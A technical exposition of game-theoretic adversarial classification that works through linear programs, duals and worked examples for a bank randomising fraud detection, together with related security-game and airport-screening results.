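Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Dueling Algorithms*, used the same idea for contests in which each of two players tries to solve a problem better than the other. In the simplest case, two search engines each rank n pages, a user wants one page drawn at random, and the engine that ranks it higher wins. An engine without competitors should list pages from most to least popular. Against that list, a rival can put the most popular page last and move every other page up one place. The rival wins unless the user wants the most popular page, which is unlikely when there are many pages of about equal popularity, so here too the players need to randomise.

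There are n! rankings of n pages, or 3,628,800 for ten pages. But the chance of winning depends only on the n² probabilities that each page lands in each position, or 100 numbers for ten pages. Immorlica and colleagues list four requirements for such a reduction, and the detection game meets all of them.

| Requirement | Ranking pages | Detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each pure strategy becomes a list of numbers | 1 or 0 for each page and position | the labels c(v) |
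| Expected payoffs are linear in each player's numbers | yes | yes |
| A short set of constraints describes the attainable lists | the probabilities for each page, and for each position, sum to 1 | each π(v) lies between 0 and 1 |
| There is a fast way to draw a pure strategy from a list | split the table of probabilities into rankings | random threshold |

The third and fourth requirements are usually the hard ones. In another of the contests, which is about compressing data, each strategy is a tree. A list of average depths describes a mixture of trees well enough to compute the payoffs, but Immorlica and colleagues knew no efficient way to tell whether a given list comes from any mixture. They instead used an approximate method that only needs good replies to the opponent's strategy. *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016) extends the approach to a contest over matchings that the 2011 method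 could not handle.

A polynomial-size linear program can still be slow to solve. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) describes the earlier algorithms for these contests as too slow for practical use. It gives a faster algorithm for ranking, but the running time still grows with the seventh power of the number of pages.

### Defenders who cannot use every classifier

In the detection game, the third requirement holds because the defender may label each vector freely. The attainable lists of detection probabilities then fill the cube [0,1]^|V|, whose corners are the classifiers. If the defender may use only some classifiers, the corners for the others are unattainable, as are some lists near them.

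Suppose that the bank can use only linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and flag an input if the total reaches some limit. With two binary features, 14 of the 16 classifiers are linear. The exceptions are the one that flags exactly 01 and 10 and the one that flags exactly 00 and 11. Checking the other 14 shows that each satisfies

c(01) + c(10) − c(00) − c(11) ≤ 1,

so every mixture of them satisfies the same inequality with π in place of c. The list (0, 0.8, 0.8, 0) is therefore out of reach. A bank that wants to flag 01 and 10 with probability 0.8 each must also flag 00 and 11 with probabilities that add up to at least 0.6, and pay for the false alarms.

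The optimal list in the running example is still achievable under this restriction, because the three classifiers in its mixture happen to be linear. A defender with a restricted set can solve the unrestricted game and check whether the resulting classifiers belong to the set. If they do, the restriction does not worsen the defender's optimal result.

### Hard limits on inspections

The reduction still works with a cap on the average rate of false alarms, because every list of detection probabilities that satisfies the cap is attainable. But a limit that has to hold every time can make some lists unattainable. If a 10 and an 11 are waiting and the bank's only analyst has time for one of them, the bank cannot inspect them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, since the expected number of inspections would be 1.4.

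The bank can inspect one of two payments with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, but not by using a shared random threshold, which would select both payments 40 per cent of the time and neither another 40 per cent. It has to pick exactly one payment each time. The same can be done with K inspections and any number of waiting inputs, provided the probabilities sum to at most K. The bank lays intervals of lengths π(v) end to end from 0, draws u uniformly from [0,1], and inspects the inputs whose intervals contain u, u + 1, ..., u + K − 1. No interval is longer than 1, so each input v is selected at most once, with probability π(v).

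Security games are built around such limits, since the defender has only a few guards for many targets and the attacker picks a target. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, noted that 10 guards and 100 targets allow 1.7 × 10^13 assignments, compared with roughly 800 in the Los Angeles airport application. They replaced the assignments with a coverage vector, which gives the probability that each target has a guard. This vector is the equivalent of π, and it works for the same reason: the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there.

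Whether the guards can produce a given coverage vector depends on how they move. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, showed that the guards can produce the coverage the program computes if each guard protects at most one target, even if some guards can protect only certain targets. In this case, the program computes the probability of sending each guard to each target. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table of these probabilities whose rows and columns each sum to at most 1 is a mixture of valid assignments, and an algorithm finds the mixture in polynomial time.

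Air marshals are harder to schedule because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Suppose flights 1 and 2 are outbound and flights 3 and 4 are return flights. One marshal can cover either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, and another can cover either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each marshal chooses between the two options with equal probability, each marshal covers each flight with probability 0.5. A program that adds these probabilities gives every flight a coverage probability of 1. But the two marshals always share exactly one flight, so they cover only three of the four. The highest coverage probability they can guarantee for every flight is 0.75.

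Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which versions of the problem have polynomial-time algorithms.

| Targets one guard can protect at once | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different options |
|---|---|---|
| one | polynomial | polynomial |
| two, such as an outbound and a return flight | polynomial | NP-hard |
| any two | polynomial | NP-hard |
| three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hardness results hold even for zero-sum games, so conflicting payoffs are not the cause. With groups of three, deciding whether the guards can protect every target with certainty means deciding whether some of the groups cover all targets without overlapping, a well-known NP-hard problem.

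In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) met the same obstacle in airport screening. This setting is closer to attack detection because most passengers are harmless. In their threat screening games, each passenger goes through a combination of devices, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector, and each device can handle a limited number of passengers per hour. They proved that finding the optimal strategy is NP-hard.

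For example, suppose there are three devices, each with time for one passenger, and three passengers, each of whom needs a different pair of devices. Checking every passenger with probability 0.5 uses each device exactly to capacity on average. But any two passengers need a device in common, so only one passenger can be checked. The three probabilities therefore cannot sum to more than 1, and here they sum to 1.5.

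Brown and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding this. Every list that satisfies the capacity constraints is attainable if and only if the constraints can be split into two families such that any two constraints in the same family either share no variables or one contains all the variables of the other. The three devices fail this condition because every two of them share one passenger, and two of them must be in the same family. When a real checkpoint fails it, they divide a device's capacity into separate quotas until the overlaps are gone. The staff can always carry out the resulting strategy, but it is guaranteed to be optimal only under certain conditions.

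The basic detection game passes this test easily because each constraint 0 ≤ π(v) ≤ 1 involves a single vector. Roussillon and Loiseau attribute this to the absence of a resource limit. Their defender refrains from flagging every vector only because false alarms lower the payoff, which doesn't affect which lists of detection probabilities are attainable.

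## Writing, solving and certifying the linear program

The defender can now search directly for the best list of detection probabilities. Proposition 2 of Roussillon and Loiseau turns this search into a linear program:

maximise −p_a Σ_i p_i G_i − (1 − p_a) Σ_v C(v) P0(v) π(v)

subject to

- G_i ≥ U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v) for every attacker type i and every vector v;
- 0 ≤ π(v) ≤ 1 for every vector v.

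(The printed version lacks the condition π(v) ≥ 0, an omission with serious consequences discussed below.)

The variables are the detection probabilities π(v) and the gain bounds G_i. The objective is the defender's expected payoff, with the loss from attacks in the first term and the loss from false alarms in the second. The right-hand side of the first constraint is a type-i attacker's expected gain from the vector v. Since the constraint holds for every v, G_i is at least the expected gain from that attacker's best vector.

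### Why the solution is a min-max strategy

Suppose the defender uses some list π. The worst case is that every attacker type picks its most profitable vector, so the defender can count on a payoff of

W(π) = −p_a Σ_i p_i max_v [U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v)] − (1 − p_a) Σ_v C(v) P0(v) π(v).

A min-max strategy maximises W(π). The maximum inside W(π) is not linear in π, so the program needs the extra variables G_i. For a fixed π, increasing any G_i lowers the objective, so the best choice for each is the smallest value that the constraints allow. That value is the maximum in W(π), which makes the objective equal to W(π). Optimising over π as well therefore gives a min-max strategy.

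Roussillon and Loiseau give a longer proof of the proposition that uses a formula for the best π in terms of the gain bounds, but they note that one can derive a similar program without the formula. The direct proof never divides by the detection stake, so the program remains correct even if the stake is zero or negative for some vectors.

The program has |V| + m variables and m|V| payoff constraints, plus the bounds on π. Giving each type its own gain bound keeps the number of constraints low. With a single variable for the defender's worst-case payoff, as in the matrix game, the program would need one constraint for every combination of choices by the m types, or |V|^m. For 1,000 vectors and ten types, separate bounds reduce the number of constraints from 10^30 to 10,000.

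Dritsoula and colleagues wrote a linear program for their simpler game in 2017. Its variables are the probabilities of the threshold rules, and its constraint for a given vector involves every rule that flags that vector. In the 2021 program, each payoff constraint contains only two variables, G_i and π(v), so the program is easier to store and solve.

### The four-vector example

With the numbers of the running example, the program is to maximise

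−0.2 G − 0.80 π(00) − 0.48 π(01) − 0.24 π(10) − 0.08 π(11)

subject to G ≥ 1 − π(00), G ≥ 2 − 2π(01), G ≥ 5 − 5π(10) and G ≥ 10 − 10π(11), with all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The coefficient 0.80, for instance, is 0.8 × 2 × 0.50, the expected false-alarm loss from always flagging 00.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. If the defender flags nothing, the thief gains 10. Reducing G by 1 lowers the defender's expected loss by 0.2, but it requires more flagging, which adds false alarms. While G is above 5, only π(11) has to rise. Between 5 and 2, each unit reduction in G requires raising π(10) by 0.2 and π(11) by 0.1, which adds 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.056 to the loss from false alarms. The increase is even smaller above 5, so the defender reduces G to 2. Below 2, the thief's gain from 01 has to fall too, so π(01) would also have to rise by 0.5 per unit. Each unit reduction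 would then add 0.296 in false alarms, which is more than the 0.2 saved.

The optimum is therefore G = 2 and π = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives the defender a payoff of −0.608. The best fixed rule guaranteed −0.72, so randomising reduces the loss by about 16 per cent.

### Two mistakes with bounds

The program is short, and someone who types it into a solver is most likely to go wrong on the bounds.

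The first mistake is to copy the program as printed, which includes π(v) ≤ 1 but omits π(v) ≥ 0. The version that Roussillon and Loiseau presented at the GameSec conference has the same omission. If the solver allows negative values, the example has no optimum. For instance, G = 100 and π = (−99, −49, −19, −9) satisfy all the printed constraints and give an objective of +88. The attack loss is 20, but the negative "probabilities" turn false alarms into a gain of 108. Larger values of G give larger payoffs without limit. The example is unbounded in this way at any attack rate below about 0.58. At higher rates the defender should flag everything, and the missing bound does no harm.

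The omission of the lower bound of zero on π is clearly a slip, because the formula for π in the same paper never goes below zero. In the card game, allowing the thief one more euro raises the defender's loss by p_a, while the matching reduction in all the π(v) appears to reduce false-alarm losses by (1 − p_a)ℓ. Without the lower bound, the program is therefore unbounded whenever ℓ exceeds about 0.0017. If the user also limits G to the largest payment in the data, 25,691 euros, the solution sets G to that limit and gives a payment of 700 euros a detection probability of about −36. Roussillon and Loiseau report about 0.9 for ℓ = 0.006, so their computation must have enforced the bound in some form. They solved their programs with PuLP, a Python library, and released the code as *Adversarial classification under uncertainty*. PuLP variables have no bounds unless the user sets them, so anyone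 who rebuilds the program there has to add the lower bound.

The second, opposite mistake is to let the solver add the constraint G_i ≥ 0 where it doesn't belong. Some solvers, such as linprog in Python's SciPy library, make every variable non-negative by default. That is right for π(v) but can be wrong for G_i, because a defender can sometimes hold attackers to a loss. As described earlier, the constraint is correct for attackers who can stay away and get 0, but it changes the game for other attackers.

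Suppose the thief in the example has already paid 3 for the stolen card. Every payoff falls by 3, including the payoff from staying away, so the thief chooses among the vectors as before. The defender should therefore keep the same strategy, and G should be −1 instead of 2. But a solver that restricts G to G ≥ 0 returns π = (0, 0, 0.4, 0.7). On the original scale, this strategy guarantees only −0.752, which is worse than the best fixed rule.

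The first mistake is easier to notice, because most solvers report that the problem is unbounded. With the second, they report an optimal solution whose only odd feature may be a gain bound of exactly 0. Declaring G_i as a free variable avoids the second mistake. G_i needs no explicit lower limit, since the cap π(v) ≤ 1 already implies that G_i is at least −U_i^d(v) for every v.

### Deriving the dual

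The program gives the defender's strategy. Its dual gives a ceiling on what any defender can achieve, and it turns out to describe the attackers. To shorten the formulas, write

F_v = (1 − p_a) C(v) P0(v)

for the expected false-alarm loss from always flagging v. In the example these are the coefficients 0.80, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

Give each payoff constraint a weight y_i(v) ≥ 0, and choose the weights so that Σ_v y_i(v) = p_a p_i for each type. Multiplying the constraints by their weights and adding them up yields

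p_a Σ_i p_i G_i ≥ Σ_i Σ_v y_i(v) U_i^u(v) − Σ_v π(v) Σ_i y_i(v) S_i(v).

The left-hand side is the defender's attack loss, so the defender's payoff is at most

−Σ_i Σ_v y_i(v) U_i^u(v) + Σ_v π(v) [Σ_i y_i(v) S_i(v) − F_v].

This ceiling still depends on π. To remove π, choose for every v a number z(v) that is at least 0 and at least as large as the expression in square brackets. Because π(v) lies between 0 and 1, each term of the last sum is then at most z(v). The dual looks for the lowest ceiling of this kind:

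minimise Σ_v z(v) − Σ_i Σ_v y_i(v) U_i^u(v)

subject to

- Σ_v y_i(v) = p_a p_i for every type i;
- z(v) ≥ Σ_i y_i(v) S_i(v) − F_v for every vector v;
- all y_i(v) ≥ 0 and z(v) ≥ 0.

The weights for type i are non-negative and sum to p_a p_i, so dividing by p_a p_i gives a probability distribution over the vectors:

α_i(v) = y_i(v) / (p_a p_i).

This is a mixed strategy for a type-i attacker, and y_i(v) is the probability that a random input comes from a type-i attacker who uses v. The sum Σ_i y_i(v) S_i(v) is the average loss the defender avoids by always flagging v, and F_v is the loss from the false alarms. The difference is the defender's surplus from flagging v. At the optimum, z(v) equals this surplus if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

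The dual objective is the defender's payoff from the best reply to the attackers' strategy α. A defender who flags nothing gets −Σ_i Σ_v y_i(v) U_i^u(v), and flagging a vector adds its surplus, so the best reply is to flag the vectors with a positive surplus. Solving the dual therefore finds the attack strategy that minimizes this payoff, which is the attackers' side of the min-max theorem.

### Certifying the solution

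In the example, the dual solution is α = (0, 0.72, 0.24, 0.04). The table shows what the defender gains and loses against this thief by always flagging each vector.

| Vector | Thief's probability α(v) | Attack loss avoided | False-alarm loss F_v | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 01 | 0.72 | 0.288 | 0.48 | −0.192 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

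No surplus is positive, so the defender cannot improve on flagging nothing. If the defender flags nothing, the thief's average gain is 0.72 × 2 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.04 × 10 = 3.04, and the defender's payoff is −0.2 × 3.04 = −0.608. None of the 16 classifiers, nor any mixture of them, does better against this thief. The strategy π = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) guarantees −0.608, so it is optimal. A reader can check this using only the table and the four payoff constraints, without trusting the solver.

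Flagging nothing would do equally well, but only against a thief who keeps to this strategy. If the bank stopped flagging, the thief would switch to 11 and gain 10 every time.

The same check works for the rounded numbers that real solvers return. The defender first clips each π(v) to the range from 0 to 1, recomputes each gain bound as the attacker's best expected gain, and evaluates the payoff. This gives a lower bound on the value of the game. For an upper bound, the defender sets any negative y_i(v) to 0, rescales the weights so that they sum to p_a p_i for each type, and adds the positive surpluses to the payoff from flagging nothing. The value of the game lies between these bounds however inaccurate the solver was, and the defender loses at most the gap between them by using the computed strategy instead of an optimal one.

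For example, a crude solver might return π = (0, 0, 0.59, 0.81) and α = (0, 0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The thief's best choice against this π is 10, which has an expected gain of 2.05, and the defender's guaranteed payoff is −0.6164. Against this α, the defender gains 0.01 by flagging 10 and 0.02 by flagging 11, so the ceiling on the defender's payoff is −0.63 + 0.03 = −0.60. This π is therefore at most 0.0164 worse than the best strategy.

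Most solvers compute the dual along with the solution, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Solvers differ in the signs they attach to dual values, and for a maximisation the y_i(v) may be negative. If the user enters π(v) ≤ 1 as a bound on the variable instead of a constraint, many solvers report z(v) separately as a "reduced cost". The defender can also ignore the reported z(v) and calculate the surpluses from the y_i(v).

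### Why attackers imitate normal inputs

The two programs have the same value at the optimum, so every inequality in the derivation of the dual must hold as an equality. This property is called complementary slackness.

A vector v can have y_i(v) > 0 only if G_i = U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v). Each attacker type therefore uses only the vectors that earn it the most against the defender's strategy. Since the defender's strategy is also a best reply to the attackers', these strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Any other pair of optimal solutions also gives an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which pair the solver returns.

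The other concerns how often attackers use each vector. The table compares the attack loss that the defender avoids by flagging v, p_a Σ_i p_i α_i(v) S_i(v), with the false-alarm loss F_v.

| Detection probability | Attack loss avoided by flagging v |
|---|---|
| π(v) = 0 | at most F_v |
| 0 < π(v) < 1 | exactly F_v |
| π(v) = 1 | at least F_v |

These conditions are Lemma C.1 in the paper, where Roussillon and Loiseau derive them without duality by considering how the defender's payoff changes when π(v) rises slightly. At an equilibrium, such a change cannot help the defender. If π(v) is strictly between 0 and 1, the defender could move it in either direction, so the gain and the loss from flagging v must be equal.

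With one attacker type, the middle row of the table determines the attacker's strategy for every vector that the defender flags some of the time:

α(v) = [(1 − p_a) / p_a] · C(v) P0(v) / S(v).

The attacker copies the normal distribution P0, but uses a vector more often if false alarms there do the defender more harm, and less often if more is at stake. If the attacker used a vector more often than the formula allows, the defender would always flag it, and the attacker would have to stop using it. If the attacker used it less often, the defender would stop flagging it, and it would become the most attractive vector. In the example, normal users send 10 three times as often as 11, but the thief sends 10 six times as often as 11 because the stake at 10 is half as large.

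Dritsoula and colleagues found that when C and S are the same for all vectors, the attacker's distribution is exactly proportional to the normal distribution over the more rewarding vectors. The vectors at either end of this range can be exceptions, because the defender may never flag the least rewarding one and may always flag the most rewarding one.

The card game leads to the same kind of imitation for a different reason. The false-alarm cost is ℓ times the amount and the stake is the amount itself, so C(v)/S(v) = ℓ for every payment. With ℓ = 0.006, the thief uses each amount that the bank sometimes flags about 3.5 times as often as normal customers do. The thief's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so these amounts make up at most 29 per cent of normal payments. When false alarms are more expensive, with ℓ = 0.074, the factor rises to 43 and the thief can concentrate on the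 largest 2.3 per cent of normal payments.

When stakes vary from vector to vector, the attacker's imitation of normal users can be heavily distorted. In one of Roussillon and Loiseau's test games, the only feature is a whole number r from 0 to 100. An undetected attack earns r, and a detected one loses 30 times the last digit of r, so an attacker caught with 29 loses 270 and one caught with 30 loses nothing. A fifth of all inputs are attacks, the defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and normal inputs follow a binomial distribution around 20. With a single attacker type, the program gives a gain bound of 23. The defender flags 30 with probability 0.23 but 29 with probability only 0.02, because the heavy penalty for being caught with 29 is enough of a deterrent. Normal users send 29 about 1.7 times as often as 30, but the attacker uses 30 about six times as often as 29.

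When there are several types, the conditions fix only the total over all types. Suppose half of the thieves in the four-vector example are card testers, who gain 3 from any payment that goes through and nothing from a blocked one. The program now has six variables and eight payoff constraints, but the optimal π is the same as before. The gain bounds are 2 for the ordinary thieves and 3 for the testers, and the defender's payoff is −0.708. The testers use only 00 and 01, which the bank never flags, and can split their attacks between the two in any proportion at equilibrium. The ordinary thieves use 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.44, 0.48 and 0.08. Each ordinary thief uses 10 and 11 twice as often as before, but there are half as many of them, so these vectors still account for 24 and 4 per cent of all attacks.

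### The disagreement over the dual

In Appendix C, Roussillon and Loiseau write down the dual of their program and conclude that it does not give the attacker's equilibrium strategy. Their conclusion contradicts the derivation above, so their argument is worth checking.

Roussillon and Loiseau's dual has variables α_v^i and π_v. The α_v^i are zero or negative and sum to −p_i for each type. They acknowledge that these two constraints could make sense for −α_v^i/p_i, which would be a probability distribution. They object, however, that π_v has no upper limit, so it need not be a detection probability, and that α_v^i does not fit the conditions of Lemma C.1. They admit that this is counter-intuitive, since the dual of one player's min-max program normally gives the other player's strategy. Their explanation is that their program maximises a piecewise-linear function and is not the standard one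 for min-max problems.

The first objection is correct but incomplete. π_v is the dual variable of the constraint π(v) ≤ 1, not a detection probability, so its name is misleading. It measures how much the defender would gain if that limit were relaxed. Roussillon and Loiseau also divide the defender's payoff by p_a, which changes the scale of the dual. The two versions correspond as follows.

| Appendix C | Dual derived above | Meaning |
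|---|---|---|
| −α_v^i | y_i(v) / p_a | p_i times the probability that a type-i attacker uses v |
| π_v | z(v) / p_a | the defender's surplus from flagging v, per attack |

With these substitutions, every constraint in Appendix C becomes a constraint of the dual above. For example, the last constraint in the appendix is π_v + Σ_i α_v^i S_i(v) ≥ −F_v/p_a. Replacing the variables and multiplying by p_a gives z(v) ≥ Σ_i y_i(v) S_i(v) − F_v.

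A variant of the running example shows that the surplus can exceed 1. Suppose the thief keeps the gain even when caught but then loses 10, as in the 2017 payoff, so that the stake is 10 for every vector. The best strategy is π = (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), with a gain bound of 0 and a payoff of −0.376 for the defender. The thief uses the four vectors with probabilities 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.24, of which the first three are proportional to the normal frequencies. A thief imitating normal inputs would use 11 with probability only 0.04, but the bank already flags 11 every time and cannot punish the thief for using it more. The surplus from flagging 11 is 0.2 × 0.24 × 10 − 0.08 = 0.40 per input. The variable π_v in Appendix C is therefore 0.40/0.2 = 2, which is possible for an amount of money but not for a probability.

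The second objection no longer holds once the signs are changed. The conditions in Lemma C.1 follow from complementary slackness, as shown above, so every optimal solution of the dual satisfies them. This is confirmed in both examples, where the dual solutions meet the conditions for every vector and give the defender's exact payoff. The program has an unusual form because it is the ordinary min-max problem written with fewer variables, and the usual relation between the two players still holds.

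The last constraint of the dual in Appendix C is an inequality, which is correct only if the original program requires π(v) ≥ 0. The program as printed omits this requirement, so its dual would have an equality there, and the surplus from flagging could not be negative for any vector. In the running example, a thief would then have to use 00 with a probability of at least 4. This is impossible, so the dual would have no feasible solution, which corresponds to the unbounded payoff found earlier.

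Roussillon and Loiseau give a second linear program, in their Proposition 3, that can be used instead of the dual. It takes the defender's min-max strategy as given and finds an α that satisfies the conditions of Lemma C.1 and puts no weight on vectors that earn a type less than its gain bound. It has m|V| variables and no objective, since any admissible α will do. The program is correct, and its solutions are the same attacker strategies that the dual produces. It can be useful when the defender's strategy did not come from a linear program, or for selecting one of several equilibria by adding an objective.

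For routine use, the dual is simpler and more robust than the second program, which has to sort the vectors by whether π(v) is exactly 0, exactly 1 or in between, and by whether they earn exactly G_i. Suppose the solver returns 0.599999 instead of 0.6 for π(10) in the running example. The thief's best gain then appears to be 2.000005, from 10 alone. The second program rules out 01 and 11, which earn 2, so it requires the thief to use 10 all the time while also limiting its use to 24 per cent of the time. It has no solution unless the user builds in a tolerance, whereas the floor and ceiling computed from the dual barely change.

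## Describing the optimum with one number per attacker type

The linear program has |V| separate unknowns for the detection probabilities, but they all follow by a simple formula from the gain bounds, one per attacker type. A defender who faces three types of attacker therefore has only three numbers to find, however many vectors there are. With a single type, the defender can find the number by sorting the vectors and adding up weights, without a solver.

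### From gain bounds to detection probabilities

Suppose the defender wants to hold type-i attackers to an expected gain of at most G_i. The program then requires G_i ≥ U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v) for every vector v. If the detection stake S_i(v) is positive, dividing by it gives

π(v) ≥ (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / S_i(v).

Each type sets a lower limit of this kind on π(v), and the defender has to respect the highest one. Going beyond it only adds false alarms. The best choice is therefore the highest limit itself, or 0 if all the limits are negative:

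π_G(v) = max{0, max_i (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / S_i(v)}.

Here G stands for the whole list G_1, ..., G_m. Roussillon and Loiseau build most of their results on this formula. In the four-vector example, G = 2 gives the same values as the linear program: 0 for 00 and 01, (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6 for 10, and (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8 for 11.

For π_G(v) to be at most 1, G_i must be at least −U_i^d(v) for every type i and vector v. The lowest attainable bound for type i is therefore the largest value of −U_i^d(v) over all vectors, which is what the attacker earns if the defender flags everything. If attackers can choose not to attack, the lowest bound is the larger of this value and 0. If the bound equals the largest gain type i can make undetected, the defender doesn't need to flag anything on account of type i.

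The formula requires positive stakes, but the linear program does not. If a stake is zero, detection makes no difference to the attacker, and every attainable bound satisfies the constraint, so the defender can leave that type out of the maximum for that vector. A zero stake occurs in one of Roussillon and Loiseau's test games, where a thief chooses a payment of a whole number of euros from 0 to 25,691. A payment of 0 euros earns nothing whether or not the bank blocks it, and at G = 0 the formula divides zero by zero. If a stake is negative, the attacker prefers to be caught. Dividing by the stake then reverses the inequality, which turns the lower limit on π(v) into an upper limit. The formula fails in this case, and the defender has to solve the linear program instead.

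The formula also requires that false alarms never benefit the defender. If attackers who do not adapt make C(v) negative for some vectors, the defender always flags those, as described earlier, and uses the formula for the rest. If normal users never send v, extra alarms there do no harm, so a solver may return a larger π(v) than the formula gives and still be correct.

### The defender's payoff as a function of G

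With F_v = (1 − p_a) C(v) P0(v) as before, a defender who uses π_G and whose attackers gain exactly their bounds gets

U^D(G) = −p_a Σ_i p_i G_i − Σ_v F_v π_G(v).

In the four-vector example, this payoff changes with the bound as follows.

| G | π_G for 00, 01, 10, 11 | U^D(G) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.000 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | −1.040 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.608 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.704 |
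| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.600 |

The payoff changes linearly between neighbouring rows. This holds in general because π_G(v) is the maximum of several linear functions of G, which makes it convex and piecewise linear. U^D is a linear function minus non-negative multiples of such functions, so it is concave and piecewise linear. Every local maximum of a concave function is global, so a defender who cannot improve the payoff by small changes to G has found the optimum.

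Roussillon and Loiseau prove in Proposition 1 that if G* maximises U^D, then π_G* is a min-max strategy and U^D(G*) is the defender's equilibrium payoff. They do this by comparing U^D with W(π), the payoff that a list π guarantees.

For any attainable G, each type i gets at most G_i under the list π_G, so the loss from attacks is at most p_a Σ_i p_i G_i. The guaranteed payoff W(π_G) is therefore at least U^D(G).

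Now take any list π, and let G^π contain the most that each type can expect against it. Since π_{G^π} is the smallest list that holds the types to these gains, π(v) is at least as large for every v, and π causes at least as many false alarms. So W(π) is at most U^D(G^π). Putting the two steps together gives

W(π) ≤ U^D(G^π) ≤ U^D(G*) ≤ W(π_G*).

No list guarantees more than π_G*. (In the first step, the printed proof has a plus sign in front of the false-alarm term where a minus sign belongs. The argument is otherwise sound.)

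Some values of G are infeasible, meaning that no strategy gives every type exactly its bound, and the proof has to work around this. Consider a game with two vectors, x and y, in which caught attackers get 0. The first type gains 2 from x and 4 from y, and the second gains 1 from x and 4 from y. The bounds (2, 1) are feasible, because the defender can flag y with probability 0.75 and never flag x. The bounds (4, 4) are also feasible, because the defender can flag nothing. But the point halfway between them, (3, 2.5), is infeasible. The first type can expect 3 only if y goes unflagged with probability 0.75, and then the second type also expects 3.

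This example also shows that the feasible values need not form a convex set, so maximising over them directly could be hard. The proof instead maximises over all attainable values, feasible or not. At an infeasible G, U^D(G) is lower than the defender's true guarantee. With the bounds (3, 2.5), π_G flags y with probability 0.375, and the first type expects only 2.5, but U^D is calculated as if it expected 3. Lowering the first bound to 2.5 raises U^D without changing the detection probabilities. Any infeasible G can be improved in this way, so it is never the maximum.

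### A rule for one attacker type

With a single type, U^D is a function of one number, and its slope shows where to stop. Suppose the defender starts with the highest bound and lowers it. Each unit saves p_a in attack losses. In return, π(v) has to rise by 1/S(v) for every vector whose undetected gain is above G, which adds F_v/S(v) to the false-alarm loss. So give each vector the weight

(1 − p_a) C(v) P0(v) / S(v).

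Lowering G helps the defender as long as the vectors with an undetected gain above G have a total weight below p_a. The optimal G is therefore the smallest attainable bound at which this total weight is at most p_a.

For the four-vector example, where p_a = 0.2, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Vector | Undetected gain | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
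| 10 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 01 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.296 |
| 00 | 1 | 0.800 | 1.096 |

Only 11 and 10 have gains above 2, and their weights total 0.056. Setting G below 2 would add 01 and raise the total to 0.296, so G = 2.

The running total also shows why some errors in the attack rate or false-alarm cost don't affect the strategy. They change the weights, but G stays the same until the total for some vector crosses p_a. In the example, any attack rate from 0.07 to 0.27 therefore gives the same strategy.

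If the total weight of all the vectors is less than p_a, the bound falls to the lowest attainable value. This happens in the earlier variant where a caught thief loses 5 and the defender loses 1 for each false alarm. The total weight there is 0.116, so G is −5 if the thief has to attack and 0 if the thief can stay away. With these values, the formula gives the same detection probabilities as before.

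Dividing a weight by p_a gives the probability that the attacker uses that vector, provided the defender sometimes flags it. The rule therefore assigns the attacker's probabilities in order, starting with the most profitable vector, until they sum to 1. In the example, 11 gets 0.04 and 10 gets 0.24. The formula would allow 1.2 for 01, but only 0.72 is left, so 01 gets 0.72. These are the same probabilities that the dual of the linear program gave for the thief.

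A defender who has a cap on the false-alarm rate instead of a false-alarm cost can also use π_G. With one attacker type, the defender lowers G until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

### The structure theorem of 2017

Dritsoula and colleagues illustrate their model with an intruder who can hit a target up to 100 times. Each hit is worth 1, so the reward r is a whole number from 0 to 100. The number of hits by a normal user follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success probability of 0.2. An intruder who is caught keeps the reward but loses c_d = 120. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm, and the attack rate is 0.2.

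The detection stake is 120 for every r, so the weight of r is 0.8 × 140/120 = 0.933 times its share of normal inputs. The rewards above G may weigh at most 0.2 together, which means that at most 21.4 per cent of normal inputs may lie above G. About 18.9 per cent lie above 23 and 26.1 per cent above 22. The gain bound is therefore 23, and the defender's strategy is

π(r) = (r − 23)/120 for r above 23, and 0 otherwise.

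Each step from one reward to the next raises the detection probability by 1/120. The defender can therefore choose a threshold r at random, with probability 1/120 for each of the 77 values from 24 to 100, and flag every reward of at least r. The rest of the time, the defender flags nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues report the same probability for the thresholds inside the defender's range.

Their structure theorem describes every equilibrium of the 2017 game in this way. Let r_1, r_2, ..., r_n be the possible rewards in increasing order, all of which normal users sometimes produce. There is a starting point k such that the defender never uses thresholds below r_k and uses each threshold above it with probability

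(r_j − r_{j−1}) / c_d.

This result follows from the formula for π_G. When the stake is always c_d, a reward r above G is detected with probability (r − G)/c_d, and the probability of each threshold is the increase in detection probability from one reward to the next. The theorem distinguishes four cases, according to what happens at the two ends of the range. In the first, the defender always flags the highest reward, and G is at its lowest attainable value. In the second, the defender sometimes flags nothing, and G equals one of the rewards, as in the example. The other two cover coincidences. For example, if a running total equals p_a exactly, every G between two neighbouring rewards is optimal.

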